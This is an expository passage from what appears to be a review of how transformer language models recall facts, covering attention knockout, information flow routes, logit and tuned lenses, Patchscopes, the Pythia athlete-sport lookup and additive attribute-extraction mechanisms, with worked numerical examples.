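The two stages may overlap in other models. *Paths Not Taken* (2025), a study of multilingual recall, marked the relation's tokens by hand instead of counting every word outside the subject as part of the relation. It found that the subject and the relation reached the last position within the same range of about ten layers. They could still peak at different layers within that range, but the result doesn't suggest that one stage ends before the next begins.

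### Why knockout and causal tracing peak in different layers

Causal tracing in GPT-2 XL had its largest effect at the last subject token after layer 15 of 48 (counting from 0), well before the middle-upper layers where blocking attention to the subject harms the prediction most. The two results are compatible because causal tracing tests where information is present, while attention knockout tests when it moves.

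Suppose the state at "Music" contains everything needed for "Apple" by layer 18, and a head copies this to "by" in layer 30. In a causal trace, restoring the clean state at "Music" would help after layer 18 or layer 25, because the head has not yet copied it, but would be too late after layer 30. With knockout, blocking layers 26 to 34 would remove the answer, while blocking layers 14 to 22 would change nothing because no copying happens there.

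In Meng and colleagues' traces, restoring attention outputs at the last position had a strong effect around layer 32 of 48. The transfer may therefore happen late, which would fit the knockout results, although the two studies used different interventions.

Knockout can also miss redundant connections, because it tests whether a connection is necessary. If heads copied "Apple" to the last position in both layer 20 and layer 35, blocking nine layers around either one would change little. A small drop is therefore only weak evidence that no information moves through the blocked connections, while a large drop is good evidence that some does.

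Knockout also cannot show whether the heads copy the finished answer or only a description of the company. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* lists this among the method's limits and adds that knockout may miss information spread over many connections.

### Information that gets around the block

Blocking attention does not remove information copied in earlier layers. If a head copied something about Beats Music to "by" in layer 10, that information would remain in the residual stream there even with layers 21 to 29 blocked. Geva and colleagues call this information leakage. They reply that blocking a window of layers instead of a single layer reduces it, and that the connections they were looking for are critical even if some information leaks.

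This is a good answer for the large drops, because leakage should normally make a drop smaller. But it doesn't help interpret small drops in the upper layers, where much of the information may have already arrived.

Widening the window also doesn't stop subject information from reaching the last position indirectly, through other tokens. "Is" and "owned" come after the subject and can attend to it, so one head could copy information from "Music" to "owned", and another could copy it from "owned" to "by". Blocking attention from "by" to the subject therefore measures only what the last position gets from the subject directly.

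When Geva and colleagues blocked "is" and "owned", they removed both the relation and anything these words had picked up about Beats Music, so the 35% to 45% effect measured for the relation may include both. Prompts that put the relation first avoid part of this problem, because "owner" in "The owner of Beats Music is" can't attend to a name that comes later. The relation's tokens had an even larger effect in those prompts, but that figure includes the first token of the prompt.

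Evidence from a different task suggests that indirect routes matter in newer models. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) traced how words such as "not" affect an answer and found more support for a route through intervening tokens than for a dominant direct contribution from the negation. It also warns that a changed answer can reflect changes in the attention weights, in the information that the heads copy, or both.

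### Measuring flow without blocking

Researchers can avoid these side effects by measuring what attention adds during a normal run. Attention weights alone are a poor measure, because a head can give a token a high weight and still copy very little from it. In tests by Mohebbi and colleagues, raw attention weights were worse than random scores at identifying the word that determines the correct grammatical form.

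A better measure uses the whole vector that a head copies, which is the attention weight multiplied by the transformed state. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) summed these vectors from the subject's tokens to the last position in Llama-3-8B (32 layers) and measured the length of the sum at each layer. The sums were large in the middle layers, broadly in line with the knockout results. They were about as large for wrong answers that draw on associations with the subject as for correct answers, and smaller only for wrong answers that had little to do with the subject. So a strong flow from the subject isn't a sign that the answer is true. Studies that keep only correct answers, such as Geva and colleagues', can't detect this.

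But the length of a vector doesn't show whether it matters for the final prediction. In *Information Flow Routes*, Ferrando and Voita (2024) instead trace the important contributions backwards from the answer. They treat the model as a graph whose nodes are the hidden states and whose connections are the operations between them. For the Beats Music prompt, their algorithm starts from the final state at "by" and lists the vectors that were added to form it. It keeps those whose importance exceeds a threshold, moves down to the states they came from, and repeats this for each one until it reaches the embeddings.

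The importance of a vector z depends on how close it is to the sum y that it helps to form:

proximity(z) = max(‖y‖ − ‖y − z‖, 0)

importance(z) = proximity(z) / total proximity of all vectors in the sum

Here ‖ ‖ means the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Suppose the state y = (4, 2) is the sum of (3, 1), (2, 1) and (−1, 0). The length of y is 6, and the distances of the three vectors from y are 2, 3 and 7. Their proximities are 4, 3 and 0, since the formula replaces the third value, 6 − 7 = −1, with zero. Dividing by the total of 7 gives importances of 0.57, 0.43 and 0.

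For attention, the algorithm treats what each head copies from each position as a separate vector. In the worked example, the weights stay at 0.30 for "Music" and 0.20 for "owned" because nothing is blocked. *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) presents a public program that displays the resulting graph for any prompt in GPT-2, OPT or Llama 2 models. The program shows attention weights next to contributions. The contributions don't have to sum to one, and they can all be close to zero in a head that adds little.

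The method can also overlook components that work against the rest. In the example, it assigns no importance to the vector (−1, 0) because that vector points away from the sum, yet removing the vector would change the state to (5, 2). And since the method never changes anything in the model, it doesn't test whether the answer depends on the routes it finds.

### Where the routes agree with patching

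Ferrando and Voita compared their routes with circuits that other researchers had found by activation patching in GPT-2 small (12 layers). On the sentences about John and Mary, the routes consisted largely of attention heads found by patching. They also included several heads that were not in the patching circuit, and these heads appeared in the routes for nearly every sentence. The extra heads disappeared when Ferrando and Voita looked only at the difference between the original sentences and a version with three different names. These heads contribute equally to the answer in both versions, so patching activations from one version into the other can't detect them.

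The methods disagreed on a task in which the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. The patching study used prompts whose first year ended in "01" as the contrast. In the routes, the heads that matter for the original prompts also matter for these. Ferrando and Voita argue that this makes sense, because the second year must still end in a number above 01, which rules out 00. When they used "00" as the contrast, the heads specific to the task became less important. They take this as a sign that patching is fragile, but patching finds only what differs between the two prompts, so a different contrast should give a different result.

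The main practical advantage is speed, because finding the routes takes only one run of the model, while patching takes a new run for every change. On a batch of 50 sentences about John and Mary, Ferrando and Voita's method took 5 seconds, while an automated patching method took 8 minutes. This speed allowed them to study 1,000 ordinary sentences in Llama 2-7B (32 layers). In its lower layers, some of the most important heads combine the pieces of a split word, which the model would have to do before it can recognise a name like "Pietro Mennea".

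*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that compares how accurately information flow routes and other methods find circuits. It replaces everything outside a proposed circuit with values from another prompt and checks whether the model still behaves the same. In this comparison, attribution and mask-optimisation methods performed best. Mask optimisation learns which connections can be cut without changing the model's behaviour. The four tasks were the John and Mary sentences, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, so the benchmark doesn't test the recall of a fact from a subject and a relation.

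Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, applied the routes to factual recall. They tested OLMo-7B, which has 32 layers with 32 heads each, on 160 facts from ten relations. In the fully trained model, 423 of the 1,024 heads passed their threshold for playing a role. Of these, 233 contributed to the sentences in general, 78 specifically to answers for a particular relation, and 99 to answers for particular facts. All 32 MLP sublayers contributed, but the method scores each of them as a single unit, which makes them look more important and more general than individual heads.

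Hakimi and colleagues sorted components by role but did not measure when the subject and the relation reach the last position, so their study doesn't test the order that Geva and colleagues found. They add that the routes can't be extracted from models that run attention and MLP sublayers in parallel. Their method therefore can't be used on GPT-J, one of the two models in Geva and colleagues' 2023 study.

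## How does the model gather facts about the subject?

Attention knockout shows that the last position depends on information it gets from the subject's tokens in the middle-upper layers, but it doesn't show what that information is. Geva and colleagues therefore examined the state at the last subject token in the layers before this transfer. They concluded that the model collects many facts about the subject there, not only the one needed to complete the prompt, in a process called subject enrichment. Most of their evidence comes from a readout method called the logit lens, so the strength of their conclusion depends on how well that method works.

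### The logit lens

The model itself turns only the final layer's states into token probabilities. The logit lens applies this last step to a state from an earlier layer and skips the layers in between:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U · LayerNorm(h))

Here h is the hidden state, LayerNorm is layer normalisation, and W_U is the output matrix. Researchers usually inspect the tokens with the highest probabilities.

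The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in a 2020 post about GPT-2, *interpreting GPT*. In the earliest layers, the top tokens were sometimes nonsense. In later layers they became plausible guesses at the next token, and the guesses then improved. For example, after "We train GPT-3, an aut", the lens first showed "oreceptor" and later "oregressive".

According to the post, the lens can work because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so a direction that stands for "Apple" at the output may well stand for it some layers earlier too. But the architecture doesn't guarantee this. A model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute the same predictions, and the lens would then return nonsense.

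Geva and colleagues applied the lens to the last subject token. For the subject "Iron Man", the top tokens at layer 40 of 48 in GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Ultron", "Avenger", "comics", "Tony" and "Stark". For the American football player Joe Montana, the top tokens at layer 22 of 28 in GPT-J included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback".

Some tokens on these lists are not facts about the subject. The first two for Iron Man are "3" and "2", which are probably guesses at the next word, since two of the films are called *Iron Man 2* and *Iron Man 3*. The list for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, contains "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

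### The attributes rate

To measure this over many subjects, Geva and colleagues needed an automatic test of whether a token is related to a subject. They searched the English Wikipedia for 100 paragraphs matching each subject's name and kept those with the exact name in the text or the title, about 58 per subject for GPT-2 XL. They split these paragraphs into tokens and removed duplicates, common words and tokens with fewer than three characters. This left an average of about 1,150 candidate tokens per subject. The attributes rate is the share of the lens's top 50 tokens that are among the candidates:

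attributes rate = (top 50 tokens that are candidates) / 50

If 24 of the 50 tokens are candidates, the rate is 48%. The candidates make up about 2% of the vocabulary, so the rate for 50 tokens drawn at random would be about 2%.

At the last subject token, the rate rose through the layers to nearly 50% in both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. In the middle and upper layers, it was much higher there than at the first subject token, the token after the subject or the last position. Blocking attention to the subject also does the most harm in these layers, so the state at the last subject token contains many related words when the last position takes information from it.

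The related words could come from the embeddings of the subject's tokens, or from what attention and the MLPs add later. Geva and colleagues first applied the lens to the average of the subject's token embeddings. The mean attributes rate was only 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J. Some names contain one revealing token, but even the best token of each name averaged 19.3% in GPT-2 XL and 28.6% in GPT-J. Attention and the MLPs must therefore add most of the related words.

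### Removing MLP and attention outputs

Geva and colleagues then used sublayer knockout, which sets the output of one type of sublayer to zero at the last subject token in ten consecutive layers. They measured the attributes rate at layer 40 of 48 in GPT-2 XL. Removing early MLP outputs lowered it by about 88% on average, which would take a rate of 50% down to 6%. Removing attention outputs lowered it by less than 30%. They found similar trends in GPT-J and at other layers of GPT-2 XL.

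They found other examples besides the one for Beats Music among the value vectors in the first 20 layers. For the composer Leonard Bernstein, a vector in layer 4 promotes "violin", "opera", "composer" and "Orchestra". For the English footballer Mark Walters, a vector in layer 10 promotes "midfielder" and "striker", but also "touchdowns" and "rebounds", which belong to other sports. These vectors seem to add a broad topic to the state rather than a specific fact about the person.

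The 88% may overstate how much knowledge the early MLPs store. Setting ten MLP outputs to zero gives the later layers input unlike any they receive in normal operation. The first MLP also does basic processing on every token, so removing it could lower the rate even if it stored no facts. But removing attention outputs is also disruptive and had a much smaller effect, so general damage is less likely to explain the whole difference.

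Attention is still needed to combine the parts of a name, and in newer models it may do more. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found that early attention and MLP sublayers at the subject's tokens both matter in all the language models it tested. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that early attention is central in most Qwen models.

### How Pythia looks up an athlete's sport

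Sublayer knockout shows that the early MLPs matter, but it doesn't show how they turn a name into facts. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to explain this neuron by neuron for a single kind of fact. They tested Pythia 2.8B (2023), whose 32 layers are numbered here from 0, on 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. In each prompt, they gave the model one example about golf and then asked for an athlete's sport. They kept only athletes for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%.

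Athletes are a good test because neither part of an athlete's name is usually enough to identify the sport. Michael Jordan played basketball, but there are many other Michaels and Jordans, so the model has to combine the two tokens before it can retrieve the sport.

The team, from Google DeepMind, found that this happens in two stages:

1. In layers 0 and 1, attention copies the first name to the position of the surname. For names of two tokens, the result is close to the sum of one vector for the first name and another for the surname.
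2. In layers 2 to 6, the MLPs convert this sum into a state from which a linear classifier can read the sport.

The evidence comes from removing parts of the model and checking what still works. A classifier built from the weights of a later attention head and the model's output matrix identified about 90% of the sports correctly at layer 6, improved little after layer 8, and reached 98% at layer 16. Replacing all attention outputs from layer 2 onwards with their average values reduced accuracy only slightly. With both the classifier and the averaged attention outputs, the MLPs up to layer 6 were enough for 85% accuracy.

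The researchers also gave the model just the name, without the example or the question, and the classifier could still identify the sport fairly accurately. This supports subject enrichment more directly than the attributes rate does, because the classifier tests for a specific correct fact, and the model retrieves that fact even when nothing in the prompt mentions sport.

### Two hypotheses about the lookup

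Google DeepMind's researchers then tested two explanations of what the five MLPs do. In the simpler one, which they call single-step detokenization, individual neurons recognise a full name and output everything the model knows about that person. A neuron can do this by computing

max(0, Michael + Jordan − 1)

where each name counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if not. The result is 1 for "Michael Jordan" and 0 for "Michael Smith" or "Keith Jordan".

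Some predictions of this hypothesis failed. If every neuron works directly from the name, the MLPs shouldn't depend on each other, but cutting the connections between them clearly hurt performance, especially the connections from the MLP in layer 2. The same neurons should also matter for every fact about a person. But when the researchers removed neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts about Michael Jordan, the effects were almost uncorrelated between facts, except between the year he entered the NBA draft and the year he played at the Olympics.

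The third test used a neuron's activity a on different names to measure how much it responds to the combination:

excess = a(Michael Jordan) − a(Michael Smith) − a(Keith Jordan) + a(Keith Smith)

A neuron that detects the full name scores 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, while one that only adds up the two parts scores 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. For the neurons that most directly affect the sport, the neuron's own activation function produced a median of about 23% of the total excess, so most of the combining happened in earlier MLPs.

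The other explanation, hash and lookup, starts from a problem with adding names together. The vectors for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, both basketball players, have the same sum as those for "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan". A neuron that simply adds up its inputs and responds to both real players must therefore also respond to at least one of the invented names. The model could avoid this if its first MLPs gave each full name its own code, unrelated to the codes of similar names. Later MLPs could then link each code to a sport.

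The strict form of this hypothesis is false. It implies that the coding layers contain no readable information about sport, but the accuracy of a classifier trained on each layer rose fairly smoothly, with a larger increase between layers 4 and 5. It also implies that these layers treat known and unknown names alike, but known names produced larger MLP outputs. The MLPs did break up the sums as predicted, and their outputs were typically 60% to 70% of the way from purely additive to not additive at all. The researchers think a weaker version of the hypothesis may be partly right but found it extremely hard to test.

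One neuron did have a clear role. Neuron 6045 in layer 5 is more active for a randomly chosen baseball player than for a randomly chosen athlete from another sport about 89% of the time. Replacing its activity with the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. Part of its function is to amplify information about baseball that is already present. It also responds to "External" in "External Links" on Wikipedia, so it isn't purely a baseball detector.

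### Why the lookup remains unexplained

Nanda and colleagues say they mostly failed to reverse-engineer the lookup, and they think the main reason is that memorised facts have little structure. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help anyone work out that George Brett plays baseball, so training can spread the two facts over many neurons in any way that works. There may be no meaningful intermediate steps to find. The researchers also had only 1,500 facts to explain five layers of about 10,000 neurons each.

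In Pythia, several MLPs share the lookup, so Beckmann's idealised account of "Michael Jordan", adapted from this work, is too simple for that model. But Beckmann argues that the weights can still store associations when a feature is spread over several neurons.

In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) construct MLPs that store given facts instead of analyzing trained ones. This can show how an MLP could store facts, but not that trained models store them the same way.

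### What the logit lens can miss

Geva and colleagues acknowledge that the logit lens is an approximation, especially in early layers. The attributes rate could therefore rise because the states become easier to read, even if they don't contain more related words. The researchers reply that the rate is low for the embeddings and still increases in the last few layers, where the lens works better. In GPT-2 XL the same matrix encodes and decodes tokens, so the lens should be able to read the embeddings too. This is good evidence that the state gains related words between the first layer and the last, but it doesn't show which layers add them.

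The lens may well show facts only some time after the model has retrieved them. For the ice hockey player Mark Messier, the top tokens at layer 25 of 48 in GPT-2 XL included "Jr", "Sr" and "era", but nothing about hockey. By layer 35 they included "Hockey", "NHL" and "Rangers". In Pythia 2.8B, a classifier could identify an athlete's sport by layer 6 of 32, though this is a different model, and choosing between three sports is easier than naming one from the whole vocabulary. If GPT-2 XL also retrieves facts early, in a form that the lens can't yet read, this would explain why removing its early MLPs ruins the lens's readout, even though that readout becomes informative only much later.

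The attributes rate also counts tokens that co-occur with the subject, whether or not they are true of it. At layer 35, the tokens for Messier included "Rangers", "Canucks" and "Oilers", three teams he played for, but also "Islanders" and "Leafs", two he didn't. Any of these could appear in a Wikipedia paragraph about him and so count as an attribute. A state that encoded only "NHL player" could get a high rate without containing anything specific to Messier.

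### The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that the logit lens works much worse on some models than on GPT-2. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token in more than half the layers was often the input token. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens consistently favoured certain tokens. Its average output differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits in most layers, while the outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models in the paper's comparison differed by only 0.0068 bits.

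One cause is that the directions in which a model encodes information shift gradually from layer to layer. The tuned lens corrects for this with a matrix A and a vector b for each layer:

tuned lens(h) = logit lens(A · h + b)

Belrose and colleagues trained A and b to make the readout match the model's final prediction at the same position, without changing the model. This made the readout's predictions less biased and more accurate in models of up to 20 billion parameters. The correction can also reveal earlier steps. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) describes a model that completes a passage containing "best of times" with "worst". The logit lens showed only noise before the last three layers, while the tuned lens showed the process starting six layers earlier.

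For subject enrichment, though, the tuned lens is trained on the wrong target, the model's final prediction. At "Man" in "Iron Man", that prediction is the next word, perhaps "is" or "3", so the lens isn't trained to show "Stark", even if the state contains it. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports a related criticism, that the tuned lens tends to skip unstated intermediate steps and show the final answer.

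The Jacobian lens, introduced in 2026, addresses this problem. It multiplies the state by a matrix J, which describes how a small change in the state affects the final layer, averaged over many prompts. If J is the identity matrix, the result is the ordinary logit lens. J also includes effects on later positions, which suits the last subject token because its information is used later in the sentence. *MicroLens* (2026), a tool that displays the residual stream through two lenses, reports that one can directly observe subject attributes moving to the last token.

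The Jacobian lens also gives noisy readouts in early layers. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, its readouts are most informative between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth (*Understanding AI from the Inside*). The lens is also an approximation, partly because it treats the remaining layers as linear (*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, 2026).

### Patchscopes

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, use a model to generate descriptions of its own hidden states. They take a hidden state from one prompt, insert it into a second prompt designed to bring out its content, and let the model continue. To find out which entity a state represents, they use a second prompt that lists a few names with descriptions and ends with a placeholder "x". They replace the state at "x" with the one from the first prompt and read the description the model generates.

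The method gives readable results in layers where the logit lens mostly fails. This is what Vicuna 13B (2023, 40 layers) generated from the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales":

| Layer | Content of the description |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | A country in the United Kingdom |
| 3 | A country in Europe |
| 4 | A title for female sovereigns and queens consort |
| 5 | The title of the Prince of Wales's wife |
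| 6 | Diana, the first wife of Prince Charles |

The state first represents only "Wales" and then takes in more of the name from right to left. Ghandeharioun and colleagues repeated this with 200 well-known and 200 obscure entities. The descriptions became more similar to Wikipedia's over the first five layers and then slowly less so, possibly because the placeholder interferes when the researchers insert the state at a later layer. Descriptions of obscure entities were much less similar to Wikipedia's than those of well-known ones.

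They also tested specific facts in GPT-J. To look for a country's largest city, they took the hidden state at the end of "United States" in an ordinary sentence and inserted it in place of "x" in "The largest city in x". Patchscopes was significantly more accurate than a trained classifier on six of 12 kinds of fact and about as accurate on five. For national currencies, its accuracy averaged 51.0% across all source layers, compared with 17.7% for the classifier. The comparison somewhat favors Patchscopes, because its answer counted as correct if it appeared within 20 generated tokens at any insertion layer, while the classifier had one attempt and often fewer than 40 examples to work with.

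When Patchscopes did worse than the classifier, it was almost always in later layers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that states there shift towards predicting the next word, which makes other facts harder to extract. The attributes rate, by contrast, keeps rising in those layers. Some of that rise may therefore reflect likely next words, such as "3" after "Iron Man", rather than additional facts.

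Patchscopes also can't separate what a state contains from what the model adds afterwards, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out. If the inserted state only identifies the United States, later layers can still retrieve New York. Inserting the state at a late layer leaves fewer MLPs to do this, but the accuracy figures count a success at any layer, so they don't show how often the state already contained the answer.

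## How is the requested attribute picked out?

If the state at "Music" is already linked to many words when attention reads it, something must make the model answer "Apple" and not "streaming". Geva and colleagues proposed that attention heads make this selection. The last position already holds information about the relation when the heads read from the subject, so they could use it to extract only the requested attribute. Later studies found other mechanisms. Some heads extract the same fact whichever relation the prompt contains. Others only carry the subject's name to the last position, where a later MLP helps turn it into the answer.

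### Extraction events

To test their proposal, Geva and colleagues multiplied each sublayer's output at the last position by the output matrix, as in the logit lens, and took the token with the highest score. If this token was the model's final answer, they counted an extraction event. In the Beats Music prompt, an extraction event in the attention sublayer of layer 33 would mean that "Apple" gets the highest score from that sublayer's output alone. The extraction rate is the share of prompts with an extraction event in at least one layer.

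In GPT-2 XL (2019, 48 layers), the extraction rate was 68.2% for attention and 31.3% for MLPs. In GPT-J (2021, 28 layers), the rates were 76.7% and 41%. Extraction by attention occurred mostly in the upper layers, where blocking attention to the subject harms the prediction most. These rates suggest that attention heads often transfer an answer that is already formed, which knockout alone couldn't show.

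The researchers then repeated the measurement for attention while blocking the last position from attending to certain tokens:

| Tokens blocked | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| The subject | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| All other tokens, including the last position itself | 31.5% | 45.6% |
| All except the last subject token and the last position | 44.4% | 34.8% |
| All except the first token of the prompt | 0% | 0% |

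Extraction therefore depends on both the subject and the rest of the prompt. In GPT-2 XL, leaving only two positions open preserved more extraction events than blocking either the subject or all tokens outside it. Geva and colleagues conclude that the critical information is concentrated in those two positions. The GPT-J results support this less well, since leaving only the two positions open preserved fewer events than blocking all tokens outside the subject. This may be partly because doing so usually blocks the first token, which has a large effect whatever the token is.

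The model can also extract some attributes without the subject. The representations of the words after the subject may already contain information about it, or the model may be able to predict a common answer from the relation alone.

MLPs sometimes produced an extraction event where attention produced none. Geva and colleagues put this at 10.2%, but it is unclear whether that is a share of all prompts or only of those with an MLP event. Either way, between 22% and 29% of the prompts had no extraction event in any sublayer, although the model answered all of them correctly. In these cases, no single output ranked the answer highest, and it became the top prediction only after the model had added several outputs together.

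### Why the attribute's rank suggests selection

Attention might simply copy the state at the last subject token. If "Apple" were already the top token there, copying would produce an extraction event without any head having to select the attribute.

Geva and colleagues checked this by applying the logit lens to the subject's state at each extraction event in GPT-2 XL. The requested attribute's average rank there was 999.5, whereas its rank in the attention output was 1, by the definition of an extraction event. So the head must have raised the attribute above roughly a thousand other tokens on average.

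However, an average rank can mislead. If the attribute ranked first in 98 of 100 cases and 50,000th in the other two, the average would be about 1,001, even though copying would explain almost every case. A median would have been more informative. The lens may also fail to detect an attribute that the state contains in another form. The head would then be converting the attribute to a different form, not selecting it from a list.

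Another possibility is that the state only identifies the company and the head's own weights supply "Apple". Geva and colleagues tested whether the heads need the enriched state by giving the attention sublayers the subject's states from earlier layers. This lowered the extraction rate by up to 50%, so the heads depend on what the earlier layers add at the subject. Using early states at the other positions had a weaker effect, which suggests that the words expressing the relation need less processing. These words still need the first layer, since the extraction rate was 0.05 when the heads received only the words' embeddings, compared with 0.59 when they received the states after layer 1.

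### Reading a head's weights as a map between tokens

Each head multiplies the states it copies by a matrix W. To see what W does to individual words, Geva and colleagues combined it with the embedding matrix E, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

G = E · W · Eᵀ

The result is a table with about 50,000 rows and 50,000 columns. The row for "iPod" shows how strongly the head would raise the score of every other token if it copied the embedding of "iPod" to the last position. For head 3 in layer 37 of GPT-2 XL, the tokens with the highest scores in this row include "Macintosh", "Mac" and "Apple".

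For each extraction event, the researchers checked whether the attribute was among the top ten tokens in the row for any of the subject's tokens. At least one head passed this test in 30.2% of events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J. (The 30.2% in the table above is a separate figure, the share of prompts that still had an event when the subject was blocked.) In GPT-2 XL, these associations were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45 of 48. Seven heads extracted the answer for at least 10% of the prompts each, and their matrices contained hundreds of associations. One of them, in layer 43, links "Helsinki" to "Finnish" and "Chicago" to "Illinois".

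The paper concludes that attention weights also encode facts, which earlier work had attributed mainly to MLPs. But the table describes what a head would do with a bare embedding, while a head in layer 37 receives a state that 36 layers have modified. Each row also covers only one token, so the table can't represent a fact that depends on a whole name, such as Michael Jordan's sport. A head that fails the test might still have weights that link the modified state to the attribute.

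Some of the associations are also guesses based on the form of a name. For the Dutch theologian Philippus van Limborch, a head in layer 44 links "van" to "Amsterdam", and another head links "Sven" to "Swedish", "Norwegian" and "Danish". These links help the model answer correctly, but they are not facts about a particular person. Showing that the model uses them would require changing the weights and checking whether the answer changes.

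### Four mechanisms that add up

In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) doubt that the heads select one attribute. They argue that several independent mechanisms each raise the score of the correct answer along with those of many wrong ones, and that the correct answer ends up with the highest score because it is the one they all raise.

They mainly studied Pythia 2.8B (2023, 32 layers), using 106 prompts they wrote themselves for ten relations, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They measured how much each head's output directly raises the score of a token. Since a head's output is a sum over the tokens it attends to, they could also split this effect by source and see how much of it came from "The Colosseum" and how much from "is in the country of". They used this to sort the heads that act at the last position:

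- Subject heads get more than ten times as much of their effect on the correct answer from the subject as from the relation. For the Colosseum, such heads raise "Italy", but also "Rome" and "Roman".
- Relation heads get more than ten times as much from the relation as from the subject. They raise the names of many countries, in much the same way for every landmark.
- Mixed heads draw substantially on both.

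The fourth mechanism is the MLP sublayers at the last position, which also raise the scores of many answers of the right type without favouring the correct one.

In this worked example, the scores are invented and only three tokens compete:

| Mechanism | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Relation heads | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Mixed heads | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
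| MLPs | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| Sum | 7.0 | 4.8 | 4.5 |

Each mechanism gives its highest score to a wrong answer, "Rome" for the subject heads and mixed heads and "Spain" for the relation heads and MLPs. Only "Italy" gets a substantial score from all four. After softmax, its probability is about 84%, compared with 9% for "Rome" and 7% for "Spain". Without the relation heads and MLPs, "Rome" would win by 4.6 to 4.0. None of the four contributions would count as an extraction event.

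The same thing can happen within a single head. For "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Chughtai and colleagues split the output of head 15 in layer 22 (counting from 0) by source token. The part from the relation's tokens favoured "games" over "basketball" by 1.082 to 1.026. The part from the name added 0.397 to "basketball", which put it ahead in the total by 1.427 to 1.354.

Chughtai and colleagues suggest that training favours this arrangement because several simple mechanisms need fewer consecutive steps than one precise lookup. Softmax also limits the effect of small errors, because a wrong answer supported by only one or two mechanisms ends up with little probability.

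### Evidence for the additive account

The model doesn't seem to select one attribute precisely, because other facts about the subject also score highly at the output. After "The Colosseum is in the country of", the top three tokens are "Italy", "Albania" and "Rome", in that order. Albania is a country unrelated to the Colosseum, and Rome is the city where the Colosseum stands. For the Eiffel Tower, the top three are "France", "Belgium" and "Paris".

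The behaviour of the subject heads is more direct evidence. In "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still raises "basketball" substantially, although the prompt doesn't ask about sport. Geva and colleagues' account would predict heads that pay more attention to the subject when the relation calls for what they extract. Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of such heads, all related to countries.

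They also tested whether relation heads depend on the subject by swapping the outputs of the top five heads between prompts about different subjects. This did not reduce performance on average for sports, but it slightly reduced the correct answer's lead over the wrong one for countries.

Over the whole dataset, subject heads contributed 18% of the correct answer's score, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLPs 30%. These shares leave out several components that lower the score. Each mechanism's importance varies between relations. Removing the relation heads' direct contribution raised the model's loss by 710% for countries but by 11% for the main nutrient in a food. Removing the subject heads' direct contribution raised the loss by 250% for countries and 17% for sports.

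Chughtai and colleagues acknowledge that the limit of ten for the ratio is arbitrary, and knowing which tokens an effect comes from doesn't always show what information it carries. In the larger Pythia 6.9B, they found a head that attends only to the relation's tokens but still raises "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. When they blocked attention from the relation's tokens to the name, the head raised the same set of sports for every athlete. So the representation at the word "sport" already contained information about the person before the head read from it. They expect larger models to use more sophisticated mechanisms, although they also found all three types of head in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B.

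Their prompts also cover only simple categories such as sports, countries and cities. Each relation has six to 15 subjects. The correct answer had to be among the model's top ten tokens, and it usually ranked first.

### Passing the subject to an MLP

A different account treats the relation as a function and the subject as its argument, as in capital(France) = Paris. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for the parts of the model that pass the argument and apply the function. Most of their detailed results come from GPT-2 small (2019, 12 layers, numbered from 0) and 225 prompts, which combine 15 countries with 15 templates. One of the prompts is "As we all know, the capital of France is".

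Applying the logit lens at the last position, they found that "France" becomes noticeable after layer 9 and that "Paris" first overtakes it after layer 10. They identified three steps:

1. Two heads, head 8 in layer 9 and head 0 in layer 10, attend mainly to the country and copy its name to the last position.
2. The MLP in layer 9 strengthens the output of the first of these heads and weakens the outputs of most others.
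3. The MLP in layer 10 shifts the state away from "France" and towards "Paris".

The evidence for the second and third steps comes from a regression that approximates an MLP's output m by the vectors it receives:

m ≈ b + w₀ · a₀ + … + w₁₁ · a₁₁ + w · x

Here a₀ to a₁₁ are the outputs of the 12 heads in the same layer, x is the state before that layer, and b is a constant vector for whatever the other terms don't explain. The MLP amplifies heads with positive weights and cancels part of the output of heads with negative weights. In layer 9, head 8 had the highest weight, at 0.08, and head 11 had the lowest, at −0.64. The MLP therefore makes head 8 stand out mostly by suppressing other heads, since it amplifies head 8 by only 8%.

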